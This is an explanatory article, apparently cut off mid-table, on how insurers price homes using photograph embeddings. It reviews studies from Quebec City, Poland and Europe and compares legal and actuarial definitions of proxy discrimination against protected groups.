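# Detecting proxies for protected characteristics in image-based insurance pricing

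## How insurers turn facts about a home into a price

In image-based insurance pricing, insurers use street, aerial or satellite photographs of a property to help set its owner's premium. A photograph can show things that an application form leaves out, such as a worn roof or a tree close to the house. It can also carry information about the residents, including their race or another protected characteristic, meaning an attribute that law forbids or restricts as a basis for insurance prices. An input that brings such information into a price is, loosely, a proxy for the characteristic.

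### Expected claim cost

An insurer has to base its price on an estimate, because it sells a promise to pay if certain events happen during the year and learns the cost only afterwards. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, contrasts this with a can of soup, whose maker knows what it cost before selling it.

The estimate starts from a unit of risk, the exposure. In homeowners insurance one exposure is one house insured for one year. A claim is a demand for payment under the policy, and the loss is the amount the insurer pays or owes on it. Two averages follow. Frequency is the number of claims per exposure, and severity is the average loss per claim. Their product is the average loss per exposure, which *Basic Ratemaking* calls the pure premium:

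losses ÷ exposures = (claims ÷ exposures) × (losses ÷ claims)

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses for a year and receives 200 claims for water damage, which cost it $2.4 million. The frequency is 0.02 claims per house, the severity is $12,000 per claim, and the expected claim cost is $240 per house. Actuaries prefer to keep frequency and severity separate because different things affect them. Poor drainage makes a flooded basement more likely, and expensive finishes make the same flood more expensive to repair.

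The premium, the price the customer pays, must also cover expenses and profit. If those take 40% of every premium, the insurer divides $240 by 0.6 and charges $400.

### Rating variables and the pricing regression

An insurer that charged $400 for every house would risk losing its safest customers. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) describes a competitor that can identify deteriorated roofs and offers a lower price to owners of sound ones. Some of those owners switch, and the first insurer is left with customers whose claims cost more than it expected when it set a single price. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz, in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* (2014), give a second reason for charging different prices: homeowners who can lower their premiums by reducing risk have some incentive to do so.

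Insurers sort houses by rating variables, the recorded facts used to calculate a premium. For a home, these include the type of construction, the age of the building and the amount of insurance. Insurers account for location by assigning a price level to each of a set of areas called territories.

The standard tool for combining these facts is the generalised linear model, or GLM, a regression in which a weighted sum of the inputs predicts claim frequency, severity or cost through a fixed function. Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, describe GLMs as close to ubiquitous in classifying risks. Let Y be the claim cost of one house over one year, X its rating variables x₁ to xₚ, and μ the expected value of Y given X. The usual pricing version is

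ln μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

where software picks the weights β to fit the insurer's past claims. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

μ = exp(β₀) × exp(β₁x₁) × … × exp(βₚxₚ)

Each term after the first is a rating factor that multiplies a base amount. Goldburd and colleagues prefer this form because a product of positive factors can never give a negative premium, and because a surcharge makes more sense as a percentage of the premium than as a flat sum.

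Here is the calculation for a 30-year-old wooden house, with invented weights of 0.08 per decade of age and 0.15 for wood construction:

| Input | Contribution to the sum | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Base (new masonry house, average territory) | 5.298 | $200 |
| Age: 3 decades × 0.08 | 0.240 | 1.27 |
| Wood construction | 0.150 | 1.16 |
| Territory | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| Expected claim cost | 5.783 | $325 |

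With the same 40% for expenses and profit, the premium is about $542. An insurer can also fit one GLM to frequency and another to severity and multiply the results. If wood construction raises frequency by 5% and severity by 10%, it raises expected cost by 15.5%.

An insurer may have hundreds of thousands of small areas to consider, far too many to enter individually in a GLM, so actuaries usually estimate territory costs in a separate spatial model and enter the result in the GLM as a fixed amount, called an offset. Goldburd and colleagues point out that, as a useful side effect, the other variables then "will not proxy" for territory. If old houses cluster in a storm-prone district and the GLM has no territory input, the weight on building age will include part of the cost of the storms, and owners of old houses in calm districts will be charged for storm risk they do not face.

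The same thing can happen with any fact missing from the model. Goldburd and colleagues give the example of the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. A GLM sometimes assigns a higher price to a policy with a larger deductible, even though it covers less. This may be because people who accept a large deductible also take more risks elsewhere, or because underwriters had already required large deductibles for houses they considered risky. The weight on the deductible is a correlation and may reflect something nobody recorded.

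The monograph treats this as a benefit for most variables, because a recorded fact improves the prediction when it also carries information about an unrecorded one. A footnote makes an exception for variables that correlate with a protected class, for which the actuary must take care that the model complies with regulation and professional standards. The footnote gives no method for checking this, and the lack of one causes much of the difficulty with photographs.

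### Named features and embeddings

Software can turn a photograph into pricing inputs in two quite different ways.

The first produces a named feature. A program records one specified thing from the image, such as the roof material or a score for the roof's condition. Carrier Management's *Using Aerial Imagery in Insurance and Related AI* (2026), a trade-press review, also lists measures of "defensible space", the cleared ground around a house that slows a wildfire. A named feature joins the other rating variables in X and gets its own weight. If a "poor roof" mark has a weight of 0.18, its factor is 1.20, and the wooden house's expected claim cost rises from $325 to $389. An actuary or a regulator can challenge that increase by asking whether houses with poor roofs have claim costs about 20% higher, and whether the program marks roofs correctly.

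A named feature can still be harmful. According to the same review, a program that systematically marks down older roofs in certain neighbourhoods, or mistakes shadows for damage, can produce systematic disparities. But because the feature has a name, everyone knows which column to examine.

The second way produces an embedding, written Z here: a list of numbers that summarises the image as a whole. The model that computes it is an encoder. Houses that look alike tend to get similar lists, but a single number in the list usually has no meaning that anyone could name. Blier-Wong explains that the pricing model uses the numbers together. In a GLM they simply extend the sum:

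ln μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + γ₁z₁ + … + γ_q z_q

where the γ are the weights on the q numbers in the embedding. Take a toy embedding of three numbers, 0.7, −1.2 and 0.4, with weights 0.10, −0.05 and 0.20. They add 0.21 to the sum, which is a factor of 1.23, and the expected claim cost of the wooden house becomes $401 instead of $325. Why this house should cost 23% more is hard to say. The reason might be the roof, the trees, the slope of the street or the cars parked outside, and no single weight separates them. Real embeddings commonly run to hundreds of numbers.

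Insurers accept this because an embedding can retain visual information that nobody thought to list as a feature. In a study of homes in Quebec City, for example, embeddings of street photographs improved predictions of how often water-damage claims occur.

An insurer rarely has enough claims to train an encoder from scratch. A large model fitted to only two hundred water-damage claims, for example, would mostly learn quirks of that sample rather than what houses look like. This is called overfitting. The usual remedy is pretraining, in which someone, often an outside company, first trains the encoder on a large and varied collection of images unrelated to insurance claims.

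The insurer can keep the encoder frozen, leaving its internal settings unchanged, run its photographs through it, and use its claims only to fit the pricing model on top. Or it can fine-tune the encoder by continuing to train some or all of those settings on its own insurance data. According to Blier-Wong, fine-tuning adapts the embedding to the insurer's houses, but with few claims it can also fit chance associations and erase patterns that would have helped with new customers. A frozen encoder avoids that danger but may suit the insurer's portfolio badly. For example, one trained mainly on houses may describe industrial buildings poorly.

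A frozen encoder keeps the associations it learned in pretraining, from images the insurer may never have seen. A fine-tuned encoder has also learned from the insurer's claims. Each round of fine-tuning creates a new encoder, which can give different numbers for the same photograph, so an examiner's finding about last year's version may not hold for this year's. Blier-Wong recommends that insurers keep the encoder fixed within each version they deploy, so that they can reproduce and compare the calculations.

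### Pricing, underwriting and claims handling

An insurer can base underwriting, pricing and claims decisions on a picture. Underwriting is the decision whether to offer cover and on what terms, and it includes refusing an applicant, cancelling a policy and declining to renew one. Pricing sets how much an accepted customer pays. In claims handling, the insurer decides what it owes after a loss.

An insurer can use the same aerial photograph of a sagging roof in underwriting, pricing and claims. An underwriter may decline to renew the policy until the owner repairs the roof. The pricing model may apply a factor of 1.20. If a storm then damages the house, a claims adjuster may compare the old photograph with a new one to separate fresh damage from wear.

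The distinction between underwriting and pricing matters because many of the rules that mention images are about underwriting and claims. According to Carrier Management, state guidance on aerial imagery concentrates on cancellations, nonrenewals and other adverse actions. It addresses whether the picture is recent, whether a roof stain is merely cosmetic, and whether the owner gets a chance to dispute the finding or make repairs. The guidance also covers significant rate changes, but a homeowner can dispute a nonrenewal notice that cites a damaged roof far more easily than a rating factor of 1.23 derived from an image embedding. A rule against refusing cover because of a bad photograph also does not settle how the photograph may affect the premium of someone the insurer accepts.

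### The legal standard for rates

Insurance in the United States is regulated mainly by the states, which share a formula for judging prices. *Standards for rates* (2020), in the Colorado Revised Statutes, reads "Rates shall not be excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory." Rates are excessive if they are likely to produce an unreasonably high long-run profit or if they include expenses out of proportion to the service. They are inadequate if they are clearly too low to sustain the projected losses and expenses, or if continuing to charge them would tend to create a monopoly.

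Unfair discrimination has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Under the Colorado text, it exists when differences in customers' prices do not fairly reflect differences in their expected losses and expenses, with some allowance for what is practical. Minnesota Statutes contain a similar test that also includes the degree of risk. The traditional reading is that people with the same risk should pay the same rate. Chibanda (2022), in *Defining Discrimination in Insurance*, traces this reading through a 1951 Arkansas court opinion about risks "of essentially the same hazard", and notes that discrimination in this context means differentiation and does not imply prejudice.

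In a presentation among the papers of the NAIC's *Special (EX) Committee on Race and Insurance Workstream Three* (2021), the American Academy of Actuaries used blue cars to illustrate unfair discrimination. The NAIC is the association of state insurance commissioners. An insurer that charges more for blue cars without evidence that they cost more to insure is discriminating unfairly. If blue cars do cost more to insure, and most of their buyers belong to one protected group, the higher price passes the traditional test because it follows expected cost. Regulators, insurers and consumer advocates disagree about whether it should pass, and about what makes a variable a proxy.

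The traditional test therefore does not, by itself, keep race out of a price. Chibanda observes that, without further clarification, some insurers could read it as allowing any classification, even a protected one, that is demonstrably related to expected costs. Other laws have to ban the use of protected characteristics. The term usually refers to race, religion and national origin, which actuaries sometimes call the "big three". Other protected characteristics vary by state and by line of insurance, meaning the kind of policy.

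Avraham and colleagues measured how much state law varies by reviewing the laws of all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for five lines of insurance and nine characteristics, including gender, age, sexual orientation, credit score and ZIP code. As of 2014, 17 jurisdictions had no ban on the use of race in property and casualty insurance, which includes homeowners policies, and 23 had none for car insurance, although the researchers had expected nearly universal bans. Only Mississippi and Massachusetts banned the use of location or ZIP code in property and casualty insurance. These counts are more than a decade old and cover only state law. Federal housing officials already held at the time that the Fair Housing Act applied to homeowners insurance. Chibanda adds that some states restrict the use of race in issuing or cancelling a policy without mentioning rates, so whether a ban applies can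 depend on whether the insurer uses race in underwriting or in pricing.

Insurers generally do not collect the big three, but a pricing model that never receives race may still receive a picture from which race can be estimated. Suppose the insurer's data has no column for the protected characteristic, D, but includes Z, the embedding of a photograph of the house. The photograph was taken to show the roof, and it also shows the cars in the drive, the upkeep of the pavement and part of the house next door. Where these details correlate with race, the numbers in Z may allow a fairly good guess at D, and the GLM may give weight to those numbers partly for that reason, without anyone at the company intending it. Looking for a forbidden column will not reveal the problem, and an insurer that wants to look further may have no record of its customers' race to compare with its prices.

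## How a street photograph becomes a rating variable

In the Quebec City study mentioned above, *A representation-learning approach for insurance pricing with images*, Blier-Wong, Lamontagne and Marceau (2024) tested whether ordinary photographs of undamaged houses help to predict the number of home insurance claims. They combined Google Street View images with public property-tax records and claims data from a large Canadian insurer. In one case, an embedding took over the predictive role of a standard rating variable.

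### Cleaning the photographs

The researchers sent Google the coordinates of each property and received one picture. Some pictures show no usable house because a truck blocks the view, the house stands far back from the road, or the owner has asked Google to blur it. To find these, the researchers ran a segmentation model, which labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, and discarded any picture in which buildings filled less than 5% of the image. This removed about 4% of the pictures.

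They used the same labels for masking. Wherever the program found a person, or an object that might be waiting for garbage collection, such as a seat, a lamp or a toy, they replaced those pixels with the average pixel value. They left the house, trees, power lines and visible parts of neighbouring homes unmasked, and counted these surroundings as part of an ideal picture.

### Training the encoder on tax records

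The encoders were pretrained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs with thousands of categories, such as bananas and baseballs. They can pick out edges, textures and shapes, but the numbers they produce may be of little use for telling one house from another. There were too few claims to fine-tune the encoders, which have 7 million to 43 million internal settings to fit. For every type of claim, more than 99% of the insurer's records show none.

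The researchers therefore fine-tuned the encoders on Quebec City's property assessments, using the 172,098 of 182,419 properties that had complete records. Each encoder learned to predict building age, number of floors, land value, building value and total value from a photograph. This step used no claims data, and the researchers froze the encoders before they turned to the insurance data.

The encoder turns a photograph into 512 or more numbers. Added layers reduce these to 128, then to 8, 16 or 32, and a last step calculates the five predictions from that short list. The predictions depend on the photograph only through this list, so training fills it with whatever helps to predict age, floors and value. The researchers then dropped the last step and kept the short list as the embedding, Z. They stopped at 32 numbers because insurers had told them that a home insurance model typically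 has 30 to 100 rating variables, and they did not want the variables from the image to outnumber the rest.

They also built two kinds of embedding that took less computation. For the frozen version, they trained only the added layers on the tax records. The other version used no tax records, only principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that compresses a long list of numbers into the few combinations that vary most from image to image. Four encoder designs, three sizes and three training methods gave 36 sets of embeddings to compare.

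The insured houses are in the city where the training photographs were taken, so the encoder was probably trained on photographs of many of them, along with their assessed values. A fine-tuned embedding may therefore contain some of what the tax assessor recorded about a house, as well as what is visible from the road. A trial in a second city would help separate the two.

### Predicting claims

The insurance data consist of about 420,000 policy records from 2009 to 2020, covering about 40,000 households. A typical record spans a little under half a year. For each peril (a cause of loss such as fire or theft), the researchers fitted a Poisson GLM, the usual GLM for counts of rare events. The model uses the earlier equation for a GLM with an embedding, but μ is now the expected number of claims in one record, and the sum has an extra term, ln ω, where ω is the fraction of a year that the record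 covers. The rating variables X are the client's age, the years since the roof was last renewed, the building's age and the limit on building coverage. The baseline model omits the embedding. The researchers fitted both models to 90% of the data and tested them on the other 10%.

They compared the models by deviance, which measures how far predictions lie from the claims that actually occurred. For a Poisson model it is

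D = 2 × Σ [ y ln(y/μ) − (y − μ) ]

where y is the actual number of claims in a record and the sum runs over all test records. The first term counts as zero when y is zero. Lower is better. Suppose a model expects 0.01 claims from a house. If the house has no claim, it adds 0.02 to the deviance, and if it has one claim, it adds 7.23. Had the model expected 0.02 claims, the two figures would be 0.04 and 5.86. A model therefore improves by raising its predictions for the houses that go on to claim without raising them for too many others. Chance decides most of which houses claim in any half-year, so even a model that knew every house's true risk would have a large deviance, and improvements of 1% can be worth having.

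| Peril | Baseline deviance | Best with embedding | Worst with embedding | Versions that beat the baseline, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewer backup | 2697.17 | 2661.36 | 2693.71 | 36 |
| Water damage | 3831.07 | 3816.33 | 3830.33 | 36 |
| Fire | 479.96 | 466.54 | 484.92 | 31 |
| Wind | 884.08 | 878.15 | 893.89 | 23 |
| Theft | 1468.91 | 1459.36 | 1478.86 | 18 |
| Other | 2028.72 | 2024.60 | 2041.15 | 7 |
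| Hail | 163.47 | 160.94 | 182.68 | 6 |
| All perils in one model | 8661.44 | 8654.87 | 8670.48 | 19 |

The best embedding cut deviance by 1.3% for sewer backup and by 0.4% for water damage. These figures are slightly optimistic, because nobody could have picked the best of the 36 versions without seeing the test data. The more convincing evidence is that every version helped with both perils, and that fine-tuned embeddings generally did better than frozen ones, which generally did better than PCA.

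Predictions for hail mostly got worse. Hail claims are about a hundred times rarer than water claims in this portfolio, and Blier-Wong and colleagues suggest that a house's appearance may have no link to its chance of a hail claim. Fire has the largest percentage gain in the table, but fire claims are also rare, and other embeddings helped more than the fully fine-tuned ones. The researchers consider the results unclear for every peril except sewer backup and water. When they modelled all perils together, the best gain was less than 0.1%.

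The embeddings did little to improve predictions of claim severity. Predictions for sewer backup improved slightly in most versions. Fire had few claims to train on, and in the worst case its test deviance rose from 47 to 307, which looks like severe overfitting.

Two features of the test make the gains hard to generalize to a real insurer. First, the baseline has only four rating variables, and none of them is location. Goldburd and colleagues warned that in a GLM without a territory input, other variables absorb part of the territory's effect. Houses on one street often look alike and share the same drains, so some of the improvement for sewer backup may be a territory effect captured through the photographs. Second, each household has about ten records on average, and the paper does not specify whether all of a household's records went to the same side of the split. If they did not, the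 models were partly tested on houses they had been fitted to.

### How the embedding replaced building age

In the baseline model for water damage, the building-age variable has a p-value of 0.006. A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if the variable had no effect after accounting for the other inputs, so 0.006 is fairly good evidence that building age matters. When the researchers added embeddings of 32 numbers, the p-value for building age rose to between 0.28 and 0.94 across the six versions they reported. These values are all above the usual threshold of 0.05, so there was no longer good evidence that building age contributed anything beyond the other inputs.

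The embedding Z already contained a good deal of information about building age, so the age column added little. An insurer could probably delete that column from the water model with little change in its predictions, which would still vary with building age through Z.

A second statistic in the paper gives an idea of how much the inputs overlap. The variance inflation factor, or VIF, rises as the other inputs become better at predicting a given input. A factor of v means that they explain roughly 1 − 1/v of its variation. These are the figures for building age with one of the encoders and embeddings of only eight numbers:

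| Model | VIF of building age | Share of building age explained by the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no embedding | 1.12 | 10% |
| PCA | 1.27 | 21% |
| Frozen encoder | 1.61 | 38% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 4.41 | 77% |

The share for the building coverage limit, which tends to follow the value of the house, rises from 4% to 52% with the fine-tuned encoder.

The 77% is hard to reconcile with the result for a larger fine-tuned encoder. When that encoder estimated building age from the photographs it was trained on, its typical error was 31 years, no better than guessing the average age every time. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

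An encoder trained to predict building age can, unsurprisingly, stand in for it. The PCA embeddings were produced without the tax records and without training to predict age, but including them still raised the p-value for building age to about 0.3. This does not prove that age stopped mattering, because overlapping inputs make each separate weight uncertain. The replacement was also only partial, since building age stayed significant in every version of the sewer-backup model, with a p-value of at most 0.0006.

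Insurers are allowed to use building age, so nobody is harmed when an embedding replaces it. The researchers could detect this replacement only because their data included a building-age column. An embedding could stand in for race in the same way, but insurers generally have no race column with which to detect it.

### What masking leaves in the picture

Blier-Wong and colleagues wrote that protected attributes should play no part in an embedding, and gave the example of a photograph that shows the race or gender of passers-by. Their main safeguard was to mask those people. However, a person on the pavement may not live in the house, so masking passers-by removes only a weak clue about the customer.

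Stronger clues remain in the image, including the house, its upkeep, the street and apparently cars, which are not on the list of masked objects. *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (2017) identified the models of cars in 50 million Street View images from 200 American cities, and used the cars alone to predict neighbourhood income levels and crime rates. It left race and education for later work. The predictions are for neighbourhoods, so they do not prove that the car in one driveway reveals much about that household.

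The researchers also relied on the embedding's narrowness, arguing that a short list of numbers trained to predict facts about the house will contain little else. That depends on the facts chosen. Three of the five were sums of money, so the embedding encodes property wealth by design. Building value is clearly relevant to home insurance because expensive houses cost more to repair. An insurer does not rebuild the land, so using land value is harder to justify. The researchers note that land value depends heavily on location, which the photograph does not record. An encoder can therefore predict land value only from visible signs of an expensive or cheap neighbourhood. Where race or religion correlates with neighbourhood wealth, those signs will correlate with race or religion too.

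The paper reports no test of whether the embeddings reveal a protected characteristic. It describes the images as cleaned of protected attributes, but does not establish whether the 8, 16 or 32 numbers in each embedding still contain information about them. Testing this would require data on the characteristic and a probe, which is a separate model trained to predict the characteristic from the embedding Z. Blier-Wong is more cautious in the 2026 survey, noting that a picture taken to assess roof damage can also show expensive vehicles, and that transforming an embedding does not guarantee that sensitive information has been removed.

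None of this means that the Quebec City model led to discriminatory prices. The paper does not report that any customer paid a premium based on it. Blier-Wong, Lamontagne and Marceau call it an exploratory proof of concept built from free data and say they were not necessarily encouraging insurers to use images. They also became more careful about what the gains mean. In their 2023 preprint of the same title, they hinted that there was "probably a causal effect" to be found in the images, but in the journal version they say only that there could be one.

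An insurer could improve on the design by training the encoder to predict facts it already collects, such as the roofing material, the facade and the presence of a garage, instead of assessed wealth. The embedding might still encode wealth, since embeddings have encoded building age without being trained to predict it.

### House photographs and car accidents

In *Google Street View image of a house predicts car accident risk*, Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński (2019) used images to predict claims in Polish motor insurance. Blier-Wong and colleagues believed that they were the first to predict claims from images, but their work came five years later. Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński did not use an encoder. They took a random sample of 20,000 policies and looked up each customer's home, and human annotators recorded seven variables from the street and satellite views: the type, age and condition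 of the house, the type and density of the neighbourhood, the apparent wealth of the residents, and the quality of the Street View image.

The researchers left the insurer's own risk model unchanged and tested whether these seven features could improve on it. Five did, at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. They measured performance with the Gini coefficient, which here describes how well a model sorts customers from low to high risk. It rose from 38.2% to 40.1% on average, and the new model did better in 18 of 20 random resamplings of the data. For comparison, all of the insurer's existing variables together had raised it from about 30% to about 38%.

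The sample is small for such rare events. Across the 20 resamplings, the score of a model with no rating variables ranged from 20% to 38%, a much wider range than the gain of about two points. The five p-values are between 0.01 and 0.04, and the researchers got them after merging each feature's original categories into two. The Polish test is still stricter than the Canadian one in one way, because the insurer's model already included the driver, the car, past claims and a zone based on the postcode. The photographs were therefore adding information about individual addresses that the postcode had missed.

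A worn facade can let water into a house but cannot cause a car crash, so the features that help predict crashes must be standing in for something else, perhaps how much people drive, where they park or how well off they are. One of the five useful features was whether the Street View image was good, bad or missing, which reflects Google's coverage. Blier-Wong and colleagues mention that the data could be biased if, for example, camera quality is higher in wealthier neighbourhoods. The annotators' direct guess at residents' wealth did not improve the model, and annotators agreed with each other less about wealth than about any other feature. Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński warned that features of a house may be a proxy for ethnicity or religion, but they did not test for this either.

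### Encoders that insurers can reuse

The Quebec City team needed more than a month of computing time to train all its encoders. An insurer starting now can use a pretrained one. Blier-Wong's survey lists general vision encoders and several geospatial ones. The geospatial encoders learn from satellite images and other map data, and can produce an embedding for any insured address. The survey's example of pricing with street photographs is still the Quebec City study.

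The closest successor, *A multi-view contrastive learning framework for spatial embeddings in risk modelling* (Holvoet, Blier-Wong and Antonio, 2025), uses satellite images. The researchers collected a satellite image of each of 95,857 places in Europe, along with counts of nearby amenities such as shops, restaurants and schools from OpenStreetMap, a public map. They trained two encoders together. One turns the image and the counts into a list of numbers, and the other does the same using only latitude and longitude. Training makes the two lists similar when they describe the same place and different when they do not. The researchers then keep only the second encoder, which has learned to turn coordinates alone into numbers that reflect what the area looks like and contains.

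Holvoet and colleagues tested their embeddings on 200,000 French property sales. Replacing latitude and longitude with an embedding of 64 numbers cut the error of a GLM for sale prices by about 21%. A more flexible model built from decision trees, which had already made better use of the coordinates, improved by about 7%. Among the embeddings of 16 numbers, the one trained without satellite pictures did slightly better. AlphaEarth, a ready-made global encoder, also improved the GLM, but the tree-based model did worse with it than with plain coordinates. In a second trial, the embeddings improved predictions of flood claim counts across Belgian postal codes. They present both trials as demonstrations, not as finished pricing models.

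The embeddings in the French trial predict sale prices well, so they must contain a lot of information about local property wealth, which will also affect any insurance price that uses them. An auditor also has to look earlier in the process, because the pricing system turns an address into an embedding without handling a picture. The system has no image to mask, and a rule that applies only when an insurer uses images of a property might not clearly cover it. Any masking would have to happen before the encoder is trained, possibly at another company. Blier-Wong notes that a provider's training records may be incomplete or unavailable, and that an error in a shared encoder can affect several insurers' calculations at once.

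Some recent work extracts named features instead of embeddings. *Estimation of Fireproof Structure Class and Construction Year for Disaster Risk Assessment* (2025) estimates two facts about a building that an inspector could check. Other researchers have extended the embedding method beyond images. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) describes ordinary motor insurance variables in words, uses a language model to turn the description into an embedding, and puts the embedding into a Poisson GLM. Its appendix tests whether the pipeline's output changes in response to words that should not influence the price, which the Quebec City study does not test.

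## What counts as proxy discrimination

Neither the Quebec City team nor the Polish one tested whether their photographs revealed race, ethnicity or religion. Even clear evidence that they did would not have settled whether prices based on the photographs were discriminatory, because insurers, lawyers and actuaries define proxy discrimination differently. A surcharge that is forbidden under one definition can be ordinary pricing under another.

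### Four definitions

The narrowest definition requires intent. In December 2020 a committee of the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers, discussed a staff draft that defined proxy discrimination as the intentional substitution of a neutral factor for a protected one. According to the minutes of NCOIL's *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting* (2020), Claire Howard of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group, supported the draft, arguing that courts already treat the use of a proxy as a form of intentional discrimination. Chibanda reports that APCIA relies on a court decision that uses the example of grey hair, which is so closely linked to age that treating people worse for having it is age discrimination. NCOIL's draft of April 2021 still required intent.

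Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, illustrate the role of intent with a 1993 Supreme Court case in which an employer fired a worker because his pension was about to vest. Years of service tend to rise with age, but the Court treated the two as separate. It would have viewed the case differently if the employer had used pension status to target workers it assumed were older.

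An embedding would rarely fail this test of intent, since nobody at the insurer chooses what its numbers represent. But Prince and Schwarcz assume that an algorithm's discrimination can count as intentional if someone knows about it and keeps using the algorithm. An insurer that finds that its prices track race and does nothing may therefore be more likely to fail the test than one that never checked, which gives insurers a reason not to check.

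Prince and Schwarcz, both law professors, define proxy discrimination without requiring intent. Under their definition, a practice qualifies if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the insurer at least partly because of that same link with the group. They imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join. The insurer is using membership as a proxy for genetic information, but probably not for race, even if the surcharge falls disproportionately on Black customers. Membership would stop predicting claims in a model that included each customer's genetic risk, but would still predict them in a model that included each customer's race.

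The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a similar comparison in 2007 for the credit-based scores that car insurers use in pricing. According to Chibanda, the scores predicted risk within each racial group, so they were not simply proxies for race. When the FTC added race, ethnicity and income to the model, the effect of the scores shrank but did not disappear. That reduction might satisfy a literal reading of "at least in part", although Prince and Schwarcz think much of the evidence indicates that credit scores measure how careful people are.

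They also distinguish three ways a protected characteristic can predict an outcome. It may cause the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. It may stand in for a cause that is hard to measure. For example, sex predicts car claims partly because girls tend to drive more safely than boys, and careful driving is difficult to record. Or it may stand in for something measurable that is missing from the data. If an employer needs tall workers but has no record of applicants' heights, an algorithm might infer sex from viewing habits, because men are taller on average. Once the data include height, inferring sex no longer improves the prediction. Race does not cause pipes to burst, so home insurance is probably more like the height example than the Huntington's one, and better records of pipes, roofs and drains should reduce how much a proxy for race improves predictions.

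Actuaries describe something similar in terms of inference. *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing*, a review of laws and pricing models, defines indirect discrimination as disproportionate treatment "by virtue of implicit inference" about protected characteristics, citing work by Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich. Two groups may have different claim costs even when their recorded facts are the same. A model that omits the protected characteristic, D, will then charge each customer an average of the two groups' costs, weighted by how likely someone with those facts is to belong to each group. This weighting is an inference about D, though nobody programmed it. It affects the price only if the inputs help predict D and D helps predict costs even after the inputs are taken into account.

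This definition applies to each customer's price, so a pricing model can fail it even when both groups pay the same on average. For example, a surcharge based on a guess that customers belong to a racial group might cancel out that group's discount for newer roofs. Judged by total premiums alone, the model would not disproportionately harm the group, so Prince and Schwarcz's definition would not cover it.

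Disparate impact is a worse outcome for a protected group under a neutral rule, whatever the cause, so it requires neither intent nor inference. Where the law recognises it, the next question is whether the insurer can justify the rule. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, told the NCOIL committee that disparate impact and proxy discrimination mean the same thing. Prince told the same meeting that proxy discrimination is a subset of disparate impact. Birnbaum's group later came close to Prince's position. Chibanda notes that it changed its wording to "unnecessary, disproportionate outcomes", and gave the example of a variable that stops predicting risk once race is in the model.

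### The same correlation, opposite verdicts

An auditor who checks only whether a feature correlates with race will get some cases wrong. In an example with invented figures, groups A and B are the same size, and two features each appear on 40% of group A's houses and 20% of group B's. The insurer uses one feature, a worn roof, to price hail damage and the other, window bars, to price water damage. The prices are expected claim costs, without expenses or profit.

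| | Worn roof, hail | Window bars, water damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in group A, with / without the feature | $300 / $100 | $200 / $200 |
| Cost in group B, with / without the feature | $300 / $100 | $100 / $100 |
| Price when D is left out, with / without the feature | $300 / $100 | $167 / $143 |
| Average price, group A / group B | $180 / $140 | $152 / $148 |

A worn roof adds $200 to the expected cost in either group, so its surcharge would be the same if the model included D. Window bars add nothing to the expected cost in either group. They predict water damage only because two thirds of the houses with bars belong to group A, whose costs are higher for some reason the data do not record. If the model included D, the $24 surcharge for window bars would disappear.

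The correlation with D is the same in both cases. Comparing average prices is even more misleading, because the price gap is $40 for the roofs, which are not a proxy, and about $5 for the bars, which are. An insurer that dropped every feature correlated with race would have to charge every house $160 for hail coverage, and owners of sound roofs would pay $60 more than their expected cost.

The bars are also a weak indicator of group membership. They raise the chance that a house belongs to group A from one half to two thirds, and a third of the people who pay the surcharge are in group B. Chibanda asks whether a proxy must correlate perfectly with a protected class or whether partial correlation is enough. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition and the actuarial one, partial correlation is enough if it accounts for some of the prediction.

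### Four features in a photograph

With real features, the verdict depends on which losses the insurer is predicting and what else is in its model.

A worn roof is the simplest of the four. Hail damages it more easily than a sound roof, whoever lives underneath.

An expensive car in the driveway has no effect on the house, so if the model gives its owner a discount, the likely reason is wealth. *Towards A Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law* (Schwarcz, 2020) explains that credit history could predict claims through income, because people on low incomes may be more likely to claim for losses only slightly above their deductible. A car that predicts claims in this way is a proxy for income. Most states do not formally forbid insurers to use income, although the FTC found that doing so was generally regarded as illegitimate. As with the Facebook group, the car is not necessarily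 a proxy for race, even if one racial group gets fewer of the discounts.

Window bars keep burglars out, but people also install them where burglary is common, so their weight in a theft model could be positive or negative. Suppose it is positive and the model has no burglary records. The bars may stand in for those records directly, which involves no protected characteristic, or they may stand in for race, which in turn stands in for the records. If the weight on the bars shrinks when an analyst adds race to the model, some of that weight came from race. If adding burglary records then removes race's contribution, the insurer can use those records as a neutral replacement.

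Sparse tree cover is harder to judge when the district was once redlined, meaning that lenders and insurers refused to serve it because its residents were mostly Black. The Federal Housing Administration's underwriting manual of the 1930s, which Chibanda quotes, advised that a stable neighbourhood needed to keep "the same social and racial classes". Suppose decades of low investment left such a district with few trees, so that more rain runs into the sewers and more basements flood. The lack of trees then predicts sewer backup for a physical reason that applies to residents of every race, and adding race to the model would leave that part of the surcharge in place. But the district's exposure to flooding would still result from racial exclusion. The model could also be using the lack of trees partly as a proxy for who lives there.

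The verdicts below apply to cases where race is the protected characteristic and nobody chose the feature to target a group. The verdicts on disparate impact apply only if, in addition, one racial group pays more because of the feature.

| Feature and use | Intentional substitution | Prince and Schwarcz | Implicit inference | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn roof, surcharge for hail | No | No | No | Yes, but easy to justify |
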